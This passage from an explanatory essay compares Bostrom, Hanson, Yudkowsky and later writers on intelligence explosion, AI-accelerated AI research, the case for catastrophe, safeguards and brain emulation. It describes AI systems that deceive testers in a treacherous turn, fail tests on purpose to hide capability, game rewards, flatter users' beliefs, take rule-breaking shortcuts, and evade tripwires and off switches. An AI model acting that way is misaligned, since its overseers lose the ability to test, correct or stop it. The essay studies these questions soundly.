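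Hanson compares Bostrom's picture to the idea of industry that someone in the year 1000 might form after hearing that it is coming, that it is powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square until everyone bowed, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Hanson worked out much of this in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion in one machine's abilities. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

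The closest real example Hanson could find was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of hypertext in 1968. Few people have had a better head start on such an important technology, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

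Hanson accepts that a winner can take everything, as our form of life seems to have done by eliminating every other form on Earth. But farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage, which he attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. Shared standards and trade between competitors also reduce a leader's advantage, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices increases it.

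Hanson thought the real disagreement was over how much a few deep insights into an AI system's architecture could improve it. He distinguished architecture, a system's few most important design features, from content, the many small parts it accumulates. If a few insights into architecture could make a system far better, one team might find them and pull ahead. But even 20 such insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it only about a million times, which he thought nowhere near enough. In nine years of working in AI, he had seen many variations on a few old architectures but no such series of insights.

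### Yudkowsky: minds have never redesigned themselves

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was comparing AI with the wrong things. Farming, science and Engelbart's tools all changed what people could do, but the human brain that produced them stayed almost the same. Evolution also rarely improved its own methods, and when it did, as with sexual reproduction, it sped up. A self-improving AI could change every part of the process, including the part that finds improvements. In his view, past economic growth is therefore a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve.

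In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky makes the disagreement more precise by asking how much new intelligence a mind gains by reinvesting what it has. If the returns are too low, growth dies out. If they are slightly better than break-even, AI speeds up the economy gradually, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If they are high and come quickly, intelligence explodes. He illustrates the importance of quick returns with the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended partly on neutrons that arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced that average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

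Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that returns are high. Natural selection did not need exponentially more time for each further gain in our ancestors' intelligence. He admits that selection may have become stronger during this period, which makes the evidence less clear.

He also explains why one project might keep its lead. Poorer countries often grow faster than the leaders because countries can copy one another's inventions, but chimpanzees fell further and further behind humans because they could not copy the genes behind human brains. He expects trailing AI projects to fall behind in a similar way if there are few projects, if they keep their research secret, and if their designs are too different for one to use another's improvements. A jump in ability near the end could then turn a lead of seven days into an unbeatable one. He thinks large enough returns would produce a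 single winner whatever the other conditions.

The argument from falling recalcitrance works the same way and has the same weakness. Hanson pointed out that many things in any economy speed one another up. Someone who picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily calculate that growth will become infinite, but in practice total growth is usually exponential. Yudkowsky is right that no earlier case is quite like a mind rewriting itself. That makes the past a poor guide, but it doesn't by itself show that the returns will be high.

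By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved partway towards Hanson's view. He noted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared ideas, and said this made a world of many competing AIs more plausible to him, though he still expected one winner.

Hanson has, if anything, become more doubtful. In later writing on fears about AI, he gives the whole foom scenario much less than a 1% chance. It requires a technical advance that is unusually large, useful for almost everything and secret for a long time, and he says each of these is rare. The system must also become an agent whose goals change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice even though they have every reason to test it. His estimate depends on these conditions being rare for AI, and some of them are correlated. For example, a large advance in a general skill such as programming would probably be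 useful for almost everything.

### Many services instead of one agent

Both men mostly imagined a single system that improves itself. The engineer Eric Drexler questions this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He says AI research is a set of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, preparing data and running tests. Developers can automate each task with a separate system that does its job and stops. Progress could then become extremely fast without any one system improving itself or having a lasting goal. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, which together could do anything a superintelligence could, including creating new services.

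Drexler shows that rapid AI progress doesn't require a single powerful agent acting independently. A company whose AI services improved fast enough could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, but people would be in charge of the company, at least at first. Drexler doesn't show that developers will choose to do without independent agents. The main difficulty is that customers may prefer them, because it is convenient to hand over a whole job.

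### AI is now speeding up AI research

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more at the start.

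The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Progress may be slower on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers.

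Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessment team had found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. With other plausible shares, Cotra finds that methods have to improve two to three times as fast.

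Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes nine times as much work, because the rate grows with the square root of the work. Across the range of relative weights Cotra considers, it takes four to nine times as much. Keeping up the new pace takes still more because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so she settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

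Cotra finds this alarming. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But her own calculation also supports Thorstad, since it takes about ten times the work to get twice the progress. The limits he describes are slowing the process down, although they haven't stopped it from accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

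The evidence on speed favours Bostrom. He predicted that AI would add to the effort behind its own improvement, and this now seems to be happening on a large scale. But the evidence is consistent with both exponential growth and an intelligence explosion, because one doubling of speed is too little to distinguish them.

Whether Anthropic has reached the crossover depends on how one counts AI's contribution. If AI has multiplied the researchers' work by ten, it supplies about nine-tenths of that work. But people still decide what to work on, and outside companies make the chips. Drexler's description also fits well, since METR measured how fast a company improves its models with AI's help, and no system was redesigning itself alone.

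### Is anyone pulling away?

Today's evidence mostly favours Hanson. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at the frontier, and the best models that anyone can download are only months behind. These gaps are much shorter than the years or decades in Bostrom's examples of nuclear weapons and rockets. The leading projects also depend on many suppliers, and most of their models are variations on a similar architecture, as Hanson expected.

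However, a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If everyone improves twice as fast, a rival three months behind is missing what used to be six months of progress. The leaders also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so their lead may be larger than it appears from public models.

Secrecy partly supports both sides. Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that guards its methods this carefully fits Yudkowsky's picture of a local takeoff. But the secrets are worth guarding only if competitors could use them, and that is why Hanson expects improvements to spread.

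Hanson was also right that content matters. In the 2008 debate he said that no clever architecture would get far without inheriting large amounts of human knowledge, and language models depend on such knowledge. But Yudkowsky correctly predicted how AI projects would acquire it. He expected each project to download a large body of data and have its own system learn from it, because different AIs could not easily exchange what they knew. Laboratories largely train their models this way, although they can also train one model on another's answers.

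One part of Hanson's objection has held up less well. He was arguing against a small project with a tiny share of the world's resources, and the leading AI laboratories are now among the largest technical projects anywhere. A project that starts with 1% of the world's capacity still has to grow faster than its competitors, but it needs fewer than seven extra doublings to match the rest of the world, compared with about 13 for one that starts with 0.01%.

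### What forecasters disagree about

In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel thought this was most of a decade away.

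Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to what they call a software-only singularity, in which a laboratory has a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Its AIs find ways to use them more efficiently, which produces better AIs, and the cycle continues through many orders of magnitude. This process might pack ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to consider such a singularity likely in the next three years. In Bostrom's terms, he and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly recalcitrance would rise if the hardware stayed the same.

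If software alone is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, a laboratory could go through one inside its own data centres before rivals learned how, which favours Bostrom's view. If each advance needs new chips and power stations, the leader has to wait for suppliers who also serve its competitors, which makes Hanson's view more plausible.

Even a software-only explosion might not stay within one project. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. But he warns that China could steal such a system in the middle of the explosion. He wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

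## Why did Bostrom expect catastrophe by default, and what remedies did he propose?

Bostrom puts his case together in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, reduces it to three premises: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, its final goal could be almost anything, and it would probably want resources, including those that people need. Bostrom concludes that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct."

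"Could easily" is weaker than "by default". To get from one to the other, each step needs more than the three premises supply.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The first superintelligence can overrule everyone else | It outgrows its rivals, and its intelligence gives it enough power |
| Its final goal ignores human welfare | Its makers try to give it a good goal and fail |
| It takes resources that people need | Its goal is open-ended, and it cares too little about people to hold back |
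| Nobody stops it in time | It passes its makers' tests, and their other safeguards fail |

Since the orthogonality thesis shows only that a bad goal is possible, the case for catastrophe by default depends mostly on the claims that people will fail to give the machine a good goal and won't notice until it is too late.

Whether intelligence brings power is a separate question from whether one project could outgrow its rivals during takeoff. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) doubts that intelligence brings power so reliably. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no mastery over us. He adds that running faster only saves time.

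Rob Bensinger replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the problem Bostrom describes. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, he says that saving time is exactly the worry. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a human scientist does about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Bensinger concedes that some discoveries need slow equipment, such as a particle accelerator, which would give people time to notice. His reply is therefore more convincing for a machine that gains power through software or persuasion than for one that has to build factories first.

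### The treacherous turn

Bostrom explains why testing such a machine before release might not help in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and in which better software makes both safer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a team builds a general AI and tests it in a sealed environment. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so the team lets it out, and it takes over.

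The trend reverses because a machine with a bad goal may become clever enough to realise people are testing it. It then has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the moment it stops behaving well the treacherous turn.

Bostrom warns against picturing too narrowly how a machine might deceive its makers. It might fail hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become. It might even let its makers scrap it if it expects them to build a successor with a similar goal, and it might break down in a way that gives them false confidence in the next design.

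The turn also doesn't require early deception. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it gives helpful answers and earns money, because these are the best ways it has to please the sponsor. Once it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, it does that instead. This case may be the hardest for testers to catch, since the AI had no hidden plan to find.

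Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers treat suffering that seems to serve no purpose as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that human minds are too limited to judge, because God may have reasons we can't grasp. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude a machine is safe because it seems safe.

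Critics of sceptical theism reply that its doubt extends to everyday moral decisions. Someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree ought to help, but a consistent sceptical theist can't rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom. If a machine can hide its intelligence, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might already be biding its time. Danaher argues that either this is absurd and Bostrom should revise the idea, or it is right and people should stop AI research at once. He doesn't fully settle the matter, but he sees one reason to lean towards the second option, which is that testers see an AI only in an artificial setting, whereas a believer has the whole world as evidence about God.

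The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a treacherous turn by deception has preconditions. The machine must have a bad goal, understand that it is being tested, and plan well enough to hide both facts. Watson could do none of this. Researchers can look for these preconditions in weak systems before they appear together in a strong one, so early tests count as evidence even if later ones count for less. Bostrom allows that there may be a period before a machine learns to conceal its deception, but he thinks it could be short. A few agents have remarked on being in a test, which suggests that machines are starting to understand when they are being tested.

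### Goals that go wrong

Most failed AI projects would produce a machine that does very little. Bostrom worries about what he calls malignant failures, which end in catastrophe and leave no chance to try again. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes, points out that such a failure requires a great deal of success, since the team must first build an unprecedentedly capable agent.

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine achieves its goal in a way its makers never meant. In his example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its makers change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes in their brains. It might meet that goal even better by copying their minds into computers and replaying one recorded minute of ecstasy for ever. Each correction removes one loophole, but a cleverer machine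 may find another.

Infrastructure profusion means turning everything within reach into equipment for a goal that sounds harmless. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might convert the solar system into computers. The paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom imagines running a factory, would convert the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips and equipment for making them.

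Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the machine could keep using resources to check its count, as in Bostrom's 32-paperclip case. Bostrom also considers a machine that stops looking once it finds a plan that is good enough. But that plan could be to take over the planet, since nothing in the goal rules it out.

Bostrom adds a third kind of failure, mind crime, in which a machine harms minds that it simulates. For example, it might study human psychology by simulating people in such detail that the simulations are conscious, and then delete them.

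Real learning systems have done similar things on a tiny scale. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it turned the brick upside down. Another agent learned to fool human judges by holding its arm between the camera and the ball it was meant to grasp. These cases support Bostrom's claim that a badly chosen measure of success can cause trouble, though Thorstad's doubt about generalising from very simple systems applies to them too.

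### Limiting the machine or choosing its motives

Bostrom sorts the remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what a machine can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants.

In a review of the book, the philosopher Paul Thorn gives boxing and tripwires as examples of capability control. Boxing restricts a machine's contact with the outside world, and tripwires shut it down if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. Designers could also build an "oracle" that only answers questions, though Bostrom fears that its answers might manipulate the people who read them. Bostrom regards all such limits as temporary aids while people work on the machine's motives.

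Davis is more confident. He thinks engineers can easily give any computer an off switch that it can't reach, and he would leave power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs that people understand well. These precautions are sensible, but an off switch helps only if people know when to use it, and a treacherous machine would give them no reason to turn it off.

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) objects that a lot has to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for Bostrom's scenario to happen. This would be decisive if the safeguards failed independently, since five safeguards that each had a 50% chance of failing would all fail only about 3% of the time. But a machine that could deceive its makers about its goals might use that one skill to pass their tests, avoid the tripwires and talk them out of using the switch, so the true chance of every safeguard failing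 could be much higher.

A machine's makers could choose its motives by writing down rules or a goal directly, by giving it modest ambitions, or by starting with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a brain emulation, and making it smarter. Every approach but the last runs into what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness must ultimately define happiness in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory, because no programming language has the concept built in.

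One solution Bostrom favours is to have the machine learn the values. He imagines sealing a description of them in an envelope and giving the machine the goal of realising whatever it says. The machine can't open the envelope, but it can study people and work out what they probably wrote. In the meantime it would have reason to avoid drastic steps, since people are unlikely to have asked for everyone's death. The machine's goal stays the same while its beliefs about that goal improve.

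Someone still has to decide which values the machine should pursue. Bostrom suggests specifying a procedure for finding the right values, because a fixed list would permanently preserve any moral mistakes in it. He calls this approach indirect normativity. His main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

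Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence would probably hold truer beliefs than we do on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion where we can. The blogger Terence Eden, in *Book Review*, calls this possibly naive and would rather "trust but verify". Davis thinks searching for a higher morality is unnecessary and dangerous, because a machine might wisely conclude that a worthier species should replace us. He would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

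Davis's warning applies most clearly to a machine told to do whatever is objectively right. Coherent extrapolated volition starts from human wishes, so a machine following it is less likely to decide against humanity. But a machine built to keep the values of 1700 might well defend slavery, which illustrates why Bostrom wants values that can improve. The serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, whose wishes to include, or what to do if those wishes conflict.

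Thorn points out that a machine with perfect goals could still do terrible harm if it were deluded about the world. Bostrom hopes that machines with different starting assumptions would reach similar conclusions given enough evidence. Thorn replies that the makers must first decide what the machine should count as evidence, a further problem that he thinks Bostrom underestimates. Thorn still accepts a modest form of the book's main thesis, that there are credible reasons to see AI as a significant risk to humanity.

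### Could the machine just learn ethics?

Davis's central objection is that Bostrom assumes engineers will solve computer vision and the rest of intelligence, but treats ethics as almost hopeless. Davis considers understanding ordinary human ethics one of the easier problems in AI. A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and would certainly need it to manipulate people. Once the machine understands morality, he can't see why making it behave morally would be technically hard.

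Davis proposes a minimum ethical standard for the machine. Its makers name a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't change their minds, and instruct it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine can read their biographies. Davis doesn't offer this as a complete ethics, but he thinks a machine that followed it wouldn't enslave or exterminate anyone.

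Bensinger answered, as Dung later did, that understanding morality doesn't make a machine moral. Bostrom had made the same point about the machine that puts electrodes in people's brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he wrote, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what we meant. It would care about our intentions only when doing so served that goal.

Bensinger also explains why the makers can't simply ask a superintelligence to solve the problem. They can test a machine's vision by giving it pictures, but its answers about ethics are harder to check because people disagree about ethics. Poor vision also makes a machine less capable, whereas bad values may leave it just as powerful. The makers would have to solve part of the problem before they could trust the machine's advice on how to make it trustworthy.

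Bensinger is right that a machine can understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it, but the order in which it acquires the understanding and the motive matters. In Bostrom's account, programmers have to write the goal before any machine understands words like "happiness", and by the time one does, it is too powerful for them to correct. If a weak machine understood such words, its makers could use that understanding to describe the goal and check how the machine interpreted it.

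Bostrom didn't expect much time between the two stages. He wrote that anyone who built an AI with an adult's grasp of language would probably have built one that could do everything else people can do, or be "but a very short step" from it. Language models, however, could discuss happiness, promises and blackmail fluently years before they could carry out long tasks alone, and some of their practical and visual skills still lag. Eden also thinks this prediction was wrong, though his claim that language models haven't accelerated science is out of date. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics and sped up AI research. Fluent language may well have been a step towards general ability, but that step took years, and developers could study and retrain the models throughout.

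This supports Davis's argument. A language model can read about Gandhi and give a sensible account of what he would have condemned, without anyone defining "condemn" in code. Getting a human concept into a machine at all, which looked nearly impossible in 2014, has turned out to be manageable. But Bensinger's part of the problem remains, because developers must still make the model act on the concept, including when it is powerful and nobody is watching. Training on human approval can fail here, since it also rewards answers that merely please the judge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite evidence that models trained this way adjust their answers to what they think a user believes.

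Even if Bostrom's whole argument is right, early safety research is worth doing only if it has a real chance of reducing the risk. Work done decades ahead may concern the wrong kind of machine, as the worry about defining happiness in code partly did. General questions, such as how to detect a machine that only pretends to share its makers' goals, have stayed more relevant.

### Agents that keep their goals in plain English

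Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language models make catastrophe much less likely. They discuss language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, researchers put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent started with a written backstory and goals, recorded what happened to it, and used these records to plan the next day.

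Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect this design to help in three ways. Developers can state a goal in words instead of translating it into a numerical reward. An agent with a written goal can tell the goal from the means, unlike one that learned to collect keys as a goal in itself because keys had opened chests. And people can read the agent's plans, whereas the numbers inside a neural network are hard to interpret.

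Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, which assume that human-level general AI arrives. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that building systems that don't seek power is much harder than building ones that do. If so, he gives a 65% chance that some systems encounter conditions that lead them to seek power, then a 40% chance that this permanently disempowers humanity, and a 95% chance that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents should cut this risk roughly tenfold. For instance, if both 40% figures fell to a third of their value and the 65% fell by a tenth, the risk would be about 1%.

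Even Carlsmith's original figure is far too low to make catastrophe the default outcome, though it is high enough to justify great caution. The tenfold cut is harder to defend. A written goal controls an agent only as well as the language model, already shaped by training, interprets and follows it. In the *Instrumental Choices* tests, most of the agents that took a shortcut had first opened a document that stated the relevant rules or limits. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make agents better at finishing tasks, which brings back the problem of badly chosen rewards. Kirk-Giannini has also stressed that the claim covers loss of control, not deliberate misuse of AI.

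### Bostrom's later view: when to build it

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and governed it well, as he hoped they would in *Superintelligence*. He asks what would give their lives purpose once machines could do everything better. The book explores what success would be like, so it doesn't retract his earlier warning about failure.

Bostrom returned to the risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when to launch superintelligence. He compares the decision to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day.

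In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of disaster is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. The limit is this high because success adds so many years; if it added only 20, the limit would fall to 33%.

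Waiting may make a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of disaster today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows the formula's results for a starting risk of 50%.

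| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety work progresses very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it progresses very fast. Under the model, it is also best to stop waiting after nearly a decade of safety work, even with a 19% chance of killing everyone, because further delay would lose more expected years of life than it saved.

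More elaborate versions allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. In another, safety work goes fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the capability quickly, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

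One version of the model includes safety tests. It assumes that a system with a 95% chance of causing disaster fails each test 95% of the time, so repeated passes are good evidence of safety. This leaves out the treacherous turn described in *Superintelligence*, in which a dangerous machine is clever enough to pass the tests on purpose. The model does at least answer Danaher's question about whether any test result could reassure Bostrom.

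In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mainly changes whose interests count. *Superintelligence* treats the loss of humanity's whole future as the catastrophe to avoid, whereas the paper's 2026 models consider only people alive today. He doesn't give his own estimate of the risk, so the paper doesn't show that he changed his mind about the danger. He argued in 2003 that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he said that he wouldn't endorse the narrower standpoint all things considered, and was examining one part of a complicated ethical question.

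In the 2026 paper, Bostrom does weaken one step of his earlier argument, calling it "far from certain" that everyone would die if people deployed a misaligned superintelligence. In the 2014 book he allowed for other outcomes, but his argument for catastrophe was that a superintelligence with bad goals would seek resources, and that this would lead to human extinction.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The criticism is partly fair, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best policy is to reach the capability sooner than we otherwise would, and a reader who remembers only the 97% will miss the assumptions behind it. But Bostrom also recommends a pause at the most dangerous stage, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

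## Was Hanson right to expect brain emulations before human-level AI?

Hanson's forecasts about em wages, cities and growth all assume that engineers will emulate human brains before they build human-level AI. This order now looks almost certainly wrong. AI already does mental work that Hanson expected it to be unable to do for centuries, while by late 2025 nobody had shown a faithful emulation of even a worm.

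### Copying a brain cell by cell

Hanson thought the three technologies that emulation needs would all probably be achievable within a century: fast, cheap computers; scans that show which brain cells connect to which, in enough chemical detail to tell the cell types apart; and models of how each type takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. In a talk on the book, Hanson says you could give the finished emulation eyes, ears and a mouth and have a conversation with it. It would remember being the human right up to the scan, so someone would have to convince it that it was the copy.

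Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of thought. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, which adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches 1. If each connection has a strength of 0.6, C fires only when A and B fire together. Anyone with these numbers can work out what C will do without knowing whether C helps to recognise faces or move a finger. An emulation repeats this sort of calculation for about 86 billion neurons, with much better models of each.

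But if both strengths were 1.2, C would fire whenever either A or B did, and a scan that records only the wiring couldn't distinguish the two circuits. So the engineers can build an emulation without a theory of thought, but they would still have to find out which physical details affect the signals and measure them.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) uses a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation reproduces a system's behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation of that person. If you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember or say that it couldn't.

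### What Hanson assumes about ems

Hanson assumes that ems can be copied exactly and run at different speeds. A "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed, living through almost three years in a day, and a "milli-em" at a thousandth of human speed. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster.

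Hanson assumes that nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond small tweaks. This fits well with the idea of copying a brain without understanding it, but it might not stay true for long. An em would be a better experimental subject than any brain researchers have had, since they could pause it, change one connection and run it again. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two, but that may be long enough for redesign, because an em researcher running at a thousand times human speed would get a thousand years of work out of each year.

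Hanson based his other assumption, that AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, on what researchers told him about how far their fields had come.

### Two to four centuries

About twenty years after he left AI research, Hanson went back to a conference in his old area. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that the area had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration.

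He then asked the same question of experts he met over the next five years. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language, and Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level twenty years earlier.

At a constant pace, an AI subfield that covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years would need 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 5% would need 400. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of the subfields would need about two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably need longer, since it would have to be good at most of them.

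The answer depends heavily on assuming a steady pace. The table gives the years that would remain after the first twenty if a field's pace had instead been doubling all along.

| Pace of progress | 5% covered so far | 10% covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 380 years | 180 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 years | 49 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 years | 30 years |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 years | 16 years |

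Most of the experts who answered early reported a steady pace, but from 2014 on, several told Hanson that their fields had sped up. Henry Kautz saw this in language over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault saw it in robotics. During those years, deep learning, the method behind today's language models, became the dominant approach in much of AI.

The result also depends on whom you ask. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, did the same division with several sets of answers. The result was 372 years for Hanson's informal survey and 36 years for a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. In the larger survey, it was 142 years using answers from people who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield, and 32 years using answers from people judging machine learning as a whole.

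*AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post written just after *The Age of Em* came out, mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had rejected Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explains that he distrusts surveys that ask for a date because researchers give different timescales when the question is worded differently, for instance when it is about people losing their jobs. That criticism is fair, but it's hard to see why the same researchers would be any better at judging what percentage of an unknown distance they had covered. Hanson later wrote that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain".

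Hanson's method had another problem, which would have been hard to spot at the time. He sensibly asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the successes in hindsight. But this treats AI as many fields that progress separately, and language models advanced translation, question answering and programming together.

### Why Bostrom expected AI to win

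Bostrom thought in *Superintelligence* that AI would probably arrive before brain emulation, even if emulation made rapid progress. He gave emulation some chance of arriving first because it needs no great theoretical breakthrough. But researchers halfway through an emulation project would already have learned some of the brain's methods, and AI developers could use those to build what Bostrom called neuromorphic AI, without copying any person's brain.

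Hanson bet Joshua Fox, at even odds, that once human-level machine minds control more computing power than ordinary humans do, emulations will control more of it than other kinds of AI. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in shares has become by the time one of them wins. Hanson reasoned that redesigning a complex system from scratch is rarely worthwhile after it has adapted in detail to everything around it, and he gives bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes as examples. The human mind is among the most intricate systems known, and the economy has adapted to it, so he expected a big advantage for whoever could copy all that detail at once.

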